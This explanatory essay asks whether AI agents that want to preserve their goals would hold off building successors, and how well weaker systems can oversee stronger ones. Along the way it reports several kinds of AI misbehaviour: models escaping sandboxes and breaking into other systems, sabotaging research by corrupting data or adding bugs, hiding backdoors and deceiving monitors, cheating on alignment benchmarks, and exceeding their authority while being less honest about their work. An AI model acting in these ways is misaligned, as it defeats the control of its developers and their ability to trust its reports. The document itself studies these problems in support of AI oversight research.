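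Delay makes sense if the agent expects to find a way to check its successor. Salib thinks AI systems would usually choose to delay. He compares the six possible orders in which an AI could acquire three abilities: recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, improving itself, and aligning what it builds. He argues that this order is the most likely, because most people can understand the danger, only a few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI at roughly human level would therefore pause until it could align its successor. If alignment turned out to be easier than he thinks, AI systems might improve themselves sooner, but people should also find it easier to align them.

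Whether the agent should accept the risk depends on what it stands to lose. In the notation used earlier to value a test, handing over without a test is better than carrying on if *p*, the chance that the successor shares the agent's goals, is greater than (*g* + *L*)/(*G* + *L*). If a good successor is worth 10 (*G*), a bad one −10 (−*L*) and carrying on 1 (*g*), the agent should hand over only if it is more than 55% sure that the successor shares its goals.

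### What if a rival builds anyway?

Salib's argument is strongest when an agent that refuses to build a successor can carry on safely. A rival's successor may make that impossible. Suppose the rival's successor would harm the agent's goals almost as much as a bad successor of its own would, so that the value of carrying on falls from 1 to −8. If the agent's successor could still hold off the rival's, and the other values stay the same, the agent should hand over once it is more than 10% sure that its successor shares its goals. If carrying on would be just as bad as building a successor with the wrong goals, any chance of success is enough, so an agent that fully understands the danger may still build.

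Salib recognises that an arms race could have this effect, but suggests that AI systems might avoid it more easily than people. There may be only a few of them at first, and a single AI with a long lead would not need to coordinate with anyone. They might also show one another their code to prove that they intend to keep an agreement. He admits that this works only if they can understand the relevant code, which may be hard for the same reason that checking a successor is hard. Checking a rival of similar ability should be easier than checking a more capable successor, so an agreement might be possible before safe self-improvement is, though it would still require much of the missing science.

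Rivals that tolerate goal drift are a harder problem for the argument. Salib suggests that AI development may resemble a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but each player wants to cooperate only if the others do. In such a game, goal-preserving agents might all refuse to build successors. A dynast tolerates drift, so evidence that a successor would be misaligned gives it no reason to refuse, and it gains most by building while the others wait.

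People may also keep building more capable AI, whatever existing systems prefer. Salib answers that existing systems might sabotage the research by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. To succeed, they would need enough power to stop every competent developer, which is much harder than declining to improve themselves. Without that power, or an agreement that also covers dynasts, an agent that refuses to build a successor keeps its goals but may lose the resources to pursue them.

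## What has checking the goals of AI systems cost so far?

AI developers can't prove what goals their models have, so they test how the models behave. This is the closest observable case to an agent checking its own successor, but here people do the checking, with help from existing models, and they want a model that behaves as intended, whether or not it shares their final values. These tests also don't settle what a model's goals are. A model may follow instructions during a test because that is its goal or because its goal is to pass. A goal-preserving agent would need to learn more about its successor than these tests reveal, though it might also be better at testing than people are.

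### How well can a weaker system oversee a stronger one?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this question with games between language models. One side, the Guard, tries to catch or stop the other, the Houdini, which tries to evade oversight. They used four games:

- Mafia. Five villagers, who are the Guards, try to work out through discussion which other player is secretly eliminating them.
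- Debate. Two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard judges which answer is right.
- Backdoor Code. The Houdini hides a malfunction in a program that otherwise works, and the Guard inspects the code.
- Wargames. The Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from the company that built it, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates and decides after five rounds whether the AI escaped.

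Engels and colleagues rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in 11. Each model had a general rating, based on people's votes between chatbots' answers, and separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game. The researchers used the relationship between these ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points higher than the Guard's. They estimated 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 9.4% for Wargames and 51.7% for Debate, where a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Wider gaps lowered the estimates further.

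A test this weak is worth much less to an agent than a perfect one. If a test catches a fraction *d* of bad successors and never rejects a good one, it is worth *d* times as much as a perfect test. If it catches 10% of bad successors, the agent should give up only a tenth as much to run it as it would for a perfect test, and will still hand over to nine out of ten bad successors.

The estimates already allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. In some of the cases Engels and colleagues modelled, where a Guard usually beats a Houdini of equal general ability, dividing a large gap in ability into smaller ones raised the overall chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. Where the Houdini has the advantage at equal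 ability, a single step appears to be best, and it fails more often than not. When Guards have the advantage, an agent can therefore make its goals safer by improving in small steps, but it may reach a given level of ability later than a rival that gets there in one step.

These are extrapolations from simple games in which the Houdinis deceived because their prompts told them to. The Backdoor Code result also partly reflects ordinary programming skill. Stronger Houdinis wrote working backdoors more often, but they were no better at hiding a working one from the Guard.

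### What can tests miss?

Researchers can find out what a test misses by planting a problem and seeing whether auditors find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Asking the models directly doesn't reveal the behaviour. An AI agent then investigated them with various tools, and the most effective tools used other models to generate a wide range of prompts.

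The audits' success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the model. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and training the model better not to confess made the audits harder still. An agent could therefore make its successor easier to audit by using only training methods that leave goals easy to find, but like insisting on a proof, this would rule out some good designs.

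Inspecting the data that a successor learns from may not be enough either. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises. A "teacher" model is told that it is obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too. The data never mentions cats, so someone who read every line of it would find nothing wrong.

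Abilities can pass in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy and answered unrelated instructions. A student built from the same model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it remained far less accurate than its teacher. A control student stayed at its original 26.6%. A student built from a different model gained almost nothing, with 9.5% accuracy compared with 9.3% for its control.

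That fits the original finding that the teacher and student must start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found that a fondness for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between two model families in either direction. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that traits could pass between models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or architecture. Its experiments used models that had not been trained to act as chat assistants, which may explain the difference. The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. *Beyond Owls* used LoRA.

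An agent that wants its successor to share its goals might welcome some hidden inheritance. But the student in the counting experiment picked up only part of its teacher's ability, so the effect is not a dependable way to copy goals. It could also pass on flaws that the agent doesn't know it has. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) has begun to study what happens to such traits over several generations of models.

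Even a model with a perfect test record may have rare faults. OpenAI tested whether models given very hard hacking tasks would try to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. In a later note in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

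Ruling out rare failures takes many tests. After 300 independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

Models can also notice that they are being tested. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so developers have to keep making their tests more realistic. The tests still appear informative, since models that scored better on one of them also tended to behave better in real use. To the company's surprise, models that often reasoned about how they would be graded heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

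### Is automation making these checks cheaper?

AI systems can now do some of the work of finding and correcting bad behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this task to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and comparing results on a shared leaderboard. The agents could not use a stronger model's answers as training data, and a method was disqualified if it clearly made the small model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

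The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven. The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve their results.

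One agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, the computing used to run a model, while each researcher received $150 an hour. On the four failures where a usable human idea scored above zero, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best such idea. Running five agents for that long would cost about $170, not counting the computers that trained the small models, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours.

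Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to an agent preparing its own successor. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct the same ten failures in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The unfinished model was slightly more capable, scoring 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, while Sonnet 5 scored 156. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the unfinished model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

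This is encouraging for goal-preserving agents, but the gap in ability was only two points, and the unfinished model had already received some alignment training. People had also decided which failures Sonnet 5 should correct and how to measure them, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could pass on its own final values. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

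The automated researchers need checking as well. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 39 (2.4%) involved cheating. Most of the agents that cheated resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Others made training data that imitated the benchmark or tried to disguise a banned plan. A monitor caught these attempts, and none became a reported method, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. The monitor that confirmed the cheating ran on Opus 4.8, as the agents did, so it might share their blind spots.

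*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce false confidence even if no system cheats. Much alignment research involves tasks with no clear test of success. If the checks on each new generation contain errors that neither people nor AI systems can spot, they may conclude that the next model is safe when it isn't. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing failures that existing benchmarks could measure. Even then, improvements from training against a single benchmark did not carry over to others, so someone has to build several good measures of each failure before cheap agents can work on it.

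Broader questions still take a lot of skilled labour. In November 2026, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its unreleased models, training data and staff. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of them, Apollo Research, will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo is assigning six people for four months. If they all work full time, that is two person-years for one of several assessments of one company. The team will look for signs that training rewarded secretly working against developers' intentions, that strong tests can provoke it, or that it has already happened inside the company. They will also assess whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

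### How much have these checks delayed AI development?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some training and monitoring its models more closely. Automated detectors now examine a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more thorough investigators. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers. A developer that monitored everything would therefore use about a sixth of its inference computing for monitoring.

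OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

Only part of this delay comes from preserving goals. Even security work partly reflects doubts about what agents will do, since a company that was certain its agents would respect its limits would have less need to confine them. But a secure environment contains an agent whatever its values, and the developer learns little about those values from it. A developer that didn't care what values its models had would still have good reason to stop them from breaking into other companies. California has sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general described as showing a loss of control. A rival that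 tolerates drift in its models' goals gains an advantage only from the checks it can safely skip.

Most of the two-week pause seems to have gone into security, since OpenAI used it to isolate its training systems and extend its monitoring. It also strengthened its alignment training. The longer hold had mixed causes. In August, OpenAI wanted to study how models behaved in smaller runs and gather more evidence of alignment before proceeding. In September, it attributed the hold to higher safety and security standards for the training environment. It has not published how much of the delay each caused.

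Another halt was more clearly due to security. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, put the halt at 11 days. It also reported that OpenAI acknowledged that requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout training slows its releases.

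Checks on behaviour are also becoming routine in development. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it, much as an agent might test a successor before handing over control. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If developers adopt this rule, they will have to repeat some of the work for every such run.

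The clearest delay caused by a model's behaviour came in late September, when OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had done, and it sometimes acted without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI had described the earlier Astra as its most aligned model yet, but this had not guaranteed that the next version would be as well aligned.

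When OpenAI shelved the model, it gave up, at least for a time, the revenue and users a more capable product might have brought. Its research may have suffered less, because the decision was about public release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in The Standard's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* that models shipped to users have to meet an extremely high standard. OpenAI has since published safety reports on a later model, GPT-6.2.

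Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and avoiding what the company calls laziness, or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but more likely to exceed its authority. If more persistent models also tend to exceed their authority, a developer that rejects every model that does so will reject some of the most productive ones, while a less demanding rival can use them.

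## Can an agent with fixed goals adapt as well as one whose values drift?

A goal-preserving agent may have to give up some ability to adapt by rejecting more productive successors, just as a developer does when it turns down a more productive model because the model exceeds its authority. How much the agent gives up depends on how many useful changes would alter its goals. It can revise its beliefs and strategies without limit, and needs to refuse only changes to its final values.

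For example, a merchant who is saving to build a theatre may learn that a harbour has silted up, which changes one of her beliefs. If she then sends her ships to another port, she changes her strategy, but she still wants the theatre.

The argument that fixed goals are no handicap relies on this difference. Suppose one artificial agent wants to make art and another wants only to expand. They start with equal resources in a large unsettled region, and an agent that reinvests everything doubles its holdings every ten years. The art-lover works out that it can make more art later if it expands first, so it reinvests everything, as its rival does. After a century, each has 1,024 times its starting resources. If the art-lover had used some of its resources for art along the way, and so doubled its holdings only every 20 years, it would have 32 times its starting resources.

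The two agents stop being equal once the art-lover starts making art, because its rival keeps reinvesting. So the art-lover's plan works best if there is little left to expand into by then, or if the art-lover can defend what it already has.

Organisations that value expansion for its own sake seem to expand more readily than those that want it as a means to something else. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano hoped that this would turn out to be an exception. He thought that if people ever build "properly consequentialist" organisations or machines, these would not have this disadvantage, since they could expand simply because expansion is useful. Real agents may not fit that description, in several ways.

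### Can an agent tell a new strategy from a new goal?

An agent can accept every harmless change only if it can recognise which changes are harmless. During the century of expansion, the art-lover and its rival behave identically, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. The art-lover has the same problem when it considers a redesign that would make its successor keener to expand. The successor might expand more because it has found a better way to make art possible later, or because it has come to want expansion for its own sake. Its behaviour would be the same in both cases until it had a chance to stop expanding.

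Suppose an agent is offered ten redesigns that would each raise its output by 5%, but one of them would also replace its goal. An agent that accepted all ten would produce 63% more. An agent that could identify the harmful redesign and accept the other nine would produce 55% more, so it would lose little output by keeping its goal. But an agent that couldn't tell them apart, and wouldn't risk its goal, would have to refuse all ten. With a test that catches the harmful redesign but also rejects four harmless ones, it would produce 28% more. Most of the disadvantage comes from refusing harmless changes.

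Better reasoning should reduce these mistakes. An agent that understands how its own design produces its goals can examine how a successor works as well as how it behaves. It can test the successor in a simulated world where expansion has ended, to see whether it starts to make art. But the successor may notice that the world is artificial, as AI models sometimes do in tests, and a new design may work in ways the agent has never studied. The problem should therefore shrink most for small changes to a familiar design, but it may remain for radical redesigns, which could also offer the largest gains.

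### Why don't animals want only offspring?

An agent that knows its goals still has to work out which actions serve them. It would need less thought if it wanted to do those actions for their own sake, as animals seem to. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, yet people want food, sex and prestige for themselves, not as a means to having descendants.

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) argues that animals want things other than descendants because they don't understand the world well enough to do best by wanting only descendants. In the paper's model, an animal decides whether to eat some food. It survives to reproduce with probability *p* if it eats and *q* if it doesn't, but it can only estimate these probabilities imperfectly. An animal that wants only to survive and reproduce will eat if its estimate of *p* is higher than its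 estimate of *q*. If it interprets its evidence correctly, no extra desire can improve its choices. If it misinterprets the evidence, it usually does better with an added liking for food or aversion to it, which changes its choice when the two estimates are close.

In one example, *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal observes it exactly. The true value of *q* is one third, but the animal's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. An animal that wants only to survive and reproduce succeeds 50% of the time. Adding a desire to eat raises this to at most 52.5%, which happens when the animal values eating one third as much as success. An animal that knew the true value of *q* would succeed 55.6% of the time without any added desire to eat.

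The added desire makes up for less than half of what the animal loses through ignorance, while knowledge makes up for all of it. This supports the case for fixed goals, at least for agents that understand their surroundings well. An agent with a single goal could also get the same benefit without the desire. In this example, wanting to eat has the same effect as overestimating *p* by one third, so a rule of thumb that favours eating in doubtful cases would work just as well. If the animal later learned the true value of *q*, it could drop the rule, but it might be unable to drop the desire.

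Desires can also cause internal conflict. An animal's judgement is more reliable in some situations than in others, so the most useful strength of a desire varies too. A hunter may have good evidence that today's hunt is dangerous, but several years of plentiful food are poor evidence against a famine next year. It therefore helps to want a steak on the table more than one at the end of a hunt. Samuelson and Swinkels think that similar effects explain why cashews are hard to resist on a coffee table and easy to leave in the pantry. People end up hiding food from themselves, which an agent that followed rules of thumb would not need to do.

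Animals have so many desires partly because natural selection can adjust a taste more easily than it can build in knowledge. A mutation may make an animal like carrots slightly more, but knowing what vitamin A does in the body would require a much more complicated brain. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that even a summary of what people know about nutrition would fill thousands of pages. An artificial agent could read them, or inherit the knowledge from its predecessor.

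*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) compares natural selection to a firm's owner and an animal to the firm's manager. The animal knows where food is today, while the record of which foods keep animals healthy builds up over many generations. A built-in taste for a varied diet lets the animal benefit from that record and still decide where to look for food. But an artificial agent can give its successor the record itself, so it has less need to build in a taste.

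Experience can still be hard to gather, however well an agent reasons. Robson and Robalino give an example with two options, each of which produces either one or two offspring. The better option produces two with probability two thirds, and the other does so with probability one third. An individual that tries each option once, chooses the one that did better and tosses a coin if they tie will choose the better option only two thirds of the time. An individual born with a preference for the better option always chooses it, so it averages 1.67 offspring, compared with 1.56 for the one that experiments. If nothing else differed, the individual born with the preference would have about twice as many descendants after ten generations.

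This advantage depends on each individual seeing few results. After seeing 25 results from each option, an individual would choose correctly about 99% of the time. Agents that share records could collect that many results quickly, unless outcomes are rare or slow to appear. In those cases, an agent that happens to want the right thing could keep its advantage for a long time.

### What does it cost to be able to learn?

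An agent that works out what is useful also has to maintain the ability to learn, and experiments on fruit flies suggest that this alone can be a burden. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, bred flies for 51 generations in conditions meant to favour learning. They first offered the flies two foods to lay eggs on, one containing bitter quinine. Later they offered both foods without quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the food that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which food to avoid therefore left more offspring, and the populations became better at learning.

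Mery and Kawecki (2003) found in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* that larvae from the populations that had evolved better learning also competed less well than larvae from control populations. The disadvantage did not depend on whether they used their ability to learn. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found a related trade-off in *Learning ability and longevity*, where long-lived flies had almost 40% lower learning ability early in life, although the difference disappeared with age.

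Fast learning may involve much smaller trade-offs in other species. *What are the costs of learning?* (Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues, 2019) reports only modest ones in a parasitoid wasp. None of these experiments compared fixed values with drifting ones. A drift-tolerant agent that learns has to maintain the ability to learn, just as a fixed-goal agent does. Only a rival that relies on built-in impulses avoids this burden, and it will do badly when conditions change unless mutation or redesign gives it new impulses.

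An agent also doesn't have to repeat its reasoning before every action. The art-lover can work out once that expansion is useful, adopt it as a standing policy and review the policy from time to time. A review lasting one day a year would take less than 0.3% of its time. Human organisations may find this harder because the people who carry out a policy have aims of their own. This difficulty could partly explain the difference Christiano noticed, and it would matter less for an agent that can reliably follow its own plans.

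### Can a means become an end?

A policy that an agent follows for long enough could become a goal. Evolution is a partial analogy. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, show that under certain assumptions, an individual with limited knowledge can make the best possible choices if it values both offspring and the actions that usually lead to them. But an individual that values food for its own sake will also give up some expected offspring to get more of it. Rayo and Robson cite the fall in birth rates as incomes rose as evidence that people readily make such trade-offs. If an agent gave its successors extra desires as shortcuts to its original goals, it would risk them sacrificing those goals to satisfy the desires when conditions changed.

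That comparison is about natural selection over many generations. Within a single lifetime, money is an obvious case, since most people spend decades acquiring it as a means to other things. Rayo and Robson note that researchers once thought brain scans could not distinguish responses to money from responses to sex. A later study found subtle differences, which Rayo and Robson attribute to money's role as a means. If they are right, long pursuit doesn't always turn a means into an end, though a difference in brain activity is weak evidence about what someone values.

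The desires that drive an agent's choices can also differ from what satisfies it. People routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy the things they choose. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that this mismatch may solve a problem with desires that adjust to past experience. Foreseeing how its future satisfaction would adjust could distort an animal's choices, and separating the desire behind a choice from the satisfaction that follows reduces the distortion. An agent built this way might keep pursuing expansion even when expansion no longer gave it the satisfaction it expected.

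For an artificial agent, the danger depends on how it learns. If it keeps learning from its results, it could come to value expansion for its own sake, as with the bold moves described earlier. Its desire for art has no visible effect during the century of expansion, so that desire could weaken without anyone noticing. Better reasoning doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the agent never decides to change its goal.

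If the art-lover knows which parts of its design produce its goal, it could exclude them from further learning. It could also keep a copy of its original self to review its plans, though the copy might not understand a much more capable successor. Or it could make a little art throughout. If an agent that reinvests everything grows by 4% a year, an art-lover that spends one hundredth of its yearly gains on art will have about 4% less than that agent after 100 years. Making some art would show if the art-lover had lost all interest in it, but not whether it would ever give up expansion for art.

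This problem could be very small for an agent that can keep its goals separate from its habits. It is more likely to persist in neural networks, where the same weights may produce both.

### What if a better model of the world leaves the goal undefined?

An agent can lose its goal even if it never comes to want anything else. This could happen to the book-counting agent described earlier, because its successor's model of the world contained only particles and forces. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is a model of what exists and what states the world can be in. Until the agent resolves the crisis, it can't plan how to achieve its goal.

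De Blanc's example is an agent that uses classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all, so the agent has to decide what its goal means.

An agent could keep its goal when its model of the world changes by defining that goal in terms of what its sensors report, since the possible reports stay the same. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. An agent that cared only about its sensor readings might manipulate them instead.

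He proposes a way to translate goals between simple models with a finite number of states. For each new state *s*, the agent estimates the probability φ(*r*|*s*) that *s* corresponds to each old state *r*. The value of *s* is the sum of φ(*r*|*s*)*U*(*r*) over all the old states, where *U*(*r*) is the value of *r*. To find these probabilities, the agent searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions about the results of actions and what the agent will observe.

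De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell when it is at either end, but it can't tell the inner positions apart. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, so the agent would still want to stand at the right-hand end. The new middle position matched each of the two old inner positions with probability of about one half.

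The same translation would have preserved a different goal less well. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the translation would have given that position its full value and the new middle position about half as much. The agent would then have valued two positions instead of one, although nobody had tried to change its goal.

Some goals may therefore be easier to keep than others. The goal of reaching the ends of the corridor was easy to translate because the agent could see when it had reached them. An agent that wants to control as much energy as possible might also be able to measure its success under many models of the world, while an agent that wants to make art might have to reconsider what counts as art. Both would have to translate their goals, but the art goal would probably take more work. A drift-tolerant agent could let its successor adopt whichever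 translation took the least effort.

Translating a goal into a new model could take considerable work. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. His program also found several solutions from different starting points, so two successors might translate the same goal differently unless they agreed on one translation. A programmer could translate the goal into many possible models before switching the agent on, but this would cover only models the programmer had thought of.

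Better reasoning could make it easier for an agent to translate its goal, but it also makes crises more likely, because the agent only has to translate its goal when its model improves. Sometimes there may be no correct translation. People who all value human life and agree about the biology of an embryo can still disagree about whether that value applies to the embryo. A more capable agent might understand such a case completely and still find that its old goal doesn't determine what to do.

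## Is the cost paid once or in every generation?

An agent that wants to preserve its goals may have to check its successors, refuse some useful redesigns and translate its goals into new models of the world. If it has to do this only once, it falls behind rivals that let their goals drift, then keeps pace with them. If it has to do this in every generation, it falls further behind each time, and even a tiny disadvantage per generation eventually leaves it with almost nothing compared with them. The argument that drift-tolerant agents would win depends on the second case, or something close to it.

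### How differences in growth change shares

Crawford models competing groups with the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory. If group *i* has a share *x*ᵢ of the total and grows at a rate *f*ᵢ, its share changes at the rate

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

where *f̄* is the average growth rate of all the groups, weighted by their shares. A group that grows more slowly than average therefore loses share even while it gets bigger. In one of Crawford's examples, a group starts with 1% of the population and grows 10% faster than everyone else each year. Crawford says that it reaches 5% within 7 years, but the equation gives about 17.

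A group can gain share for a long time and still lose in the end. In Crawford's example, three groups start with 98.8%, 1% and 0.2% of the population and grow at rates of 1, 1.5 and 1.8. The second group rises to just over 20%, because at first almost everyone else is growing more slowly, and then declines as the third takes over. A goal-preserving line could likewise gain on impatient rivals for many generations, then lose to a drift-tolerant line that started with a tiny share.

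But the group growing fastest at any given moment doesn't always win. In another of Crawford's examples, ten groups take turns growing at a rate of 2 and otherwise grow at 0.8. An eleventh group starts with only a 5% share but grows at a steady 1.5, and it ends up ahead of them all. The outcome depends on average growth over many generations, which Crawford thinks is very hard to estimate for real groups.

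If the cost recurs in every generation, its effect compounds. Suppose two lines start with equal resources, and checking successors reduces the goal-preserving line's growth factor by 1% per generation, so that when its rival doubles, it grows by a factor of 1.98. After 100 generations, it has 37% as much as its rival, or 27% of the total. After 1,000 generations, it has about 0.004% of the total.

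Now suppose that the goal-preserving line waits once, while its rival doubles twice, and then grows just as fast. It has a quarter as much as its rival, or 20% of the total, and it keeps that share. In the replicator equation, two lines with the same growth rate both grow at the average rate, so neither share changes. This table adds two cases in which the cost returns but gets smaller:

| Cost to the goal-preserving line | Share after 100 generations | After 1,000 | After 1 million |
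|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every generation | 27% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| One delay of two doublings | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10%, then 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10%/*n*) | 37% | 32% | 19% |

The 20% gap is permanent only while growth stays exponential. If limits later hold both lines to the same fixed gain each year, the relative gap shrinks. For example, lines that start with 1 and 4 units and gain one unit a year will have 101 and 104 after a century. But if larger holdings grow by a higher percentage, the early lead keeps widening.

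A one-time cost can still be serious. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano 2019) suggests that AI systems might get a one-time advantage if they care more about the long-term future than people do, but that this wouldn't change the basic dynamics of competition. Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the universe's potential value.

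### How quickly must the cost shrink?

Agents may get better at checking successors with practice, so the cost could fall without disappearing. Let *c*ₙ be the fraction of its resources that the goal-preserving line loses relative to its rival in generation *n*. After *N* generations, the line has (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)…(1 − *c*_N) times the resources of its rival. It keeps a lasting share only if this product stays above some positive number.

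If every generation's cost *c* is below 100%, the product of the factors 1 − *c* stays above some positive level exactly when the costs have a finite sum. Each factor is at most *e*^(−*c*), so the product is at most *e* raised to minus the sum of the costs, and it falls to zero if that sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the costs after some generation add up to less than a half. Because (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) is never less than 1 − *a* − *b*, those later costs can reduce what the line would otherwise have by at most half.

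If the cost starts at 10% and halves each generation, the total never exceeds 20%, and the line ends up with about 0.81 times as much as its rival. If the cost is 10%/*n* in generation *n*, it also shrinks towards zero, but the total grows without limit. The line then has about 0.24 times as much as its rival after a million generations, and this ratio halves each time the number of generations grows about a thousandfold. A loss this slow may never matter in practice, since it takes more than half a million generations to equal the loss from a single delay long enough for the rival to double twice.

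This also limits what follows from Crawford's model. Crawford proves that a group which always grows faster than its only rival ends up with everything. But the proof applies only when growth rates depend solely on the groups' current shares, so it doesn't cover an advantage that shrinks over time because agents find better ways to check their successors.

The number of generations may be limited too. If designs stop improving after 50 redesigns, a 1% loss at each one leaves the goal-preserving line with 38% of the total.

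### Could an agent solve the problem once?

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost all human work, would make it possible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that pursue them for millions or even trillions of years. The paper does not argue that this is likely or desirable.

Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that AGI systems need not age or die, and that it may be possible to copy them exactly, like other software. If a system's goals drift anyway, it may be possible to reset it to an earlier state. The system would also lose what it had learned since then, unless it could relearn it from its records.

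Copies can still pick up errors. Digital error correction deals with this by storing extra information that lets a computer detect and repair them. In the comments on *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte of data intact for a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues answered with an example based on ordinary computer memory, in which each bit has a chance of about 1.5 in 100 billion of flipping on any given day:

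- With one copy of each bit, a bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without an error.
- With three copies, the computer resets all three to the majority value once a day. An error becomes permanent only if two copies flip on the same day. Over a billion years, that would still happen to one or two million of the petabyte's 8 million billion bits.
- With five copies, three would have to flip on the same day. The whole petabyte then has a 99.99% chance of surviving without an error.

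Going from three copies to five takes two thirds more storage and makes a permanent error about 20 billion times less likely. A fire or earthquake can still destroy all five copies of a bit at once, so the example puts a set of five copies at each of five sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its set on any day, and the others replace it within a day, the chance that at least one set always survives is 99.96%. The data then takes up 25 times its original size.

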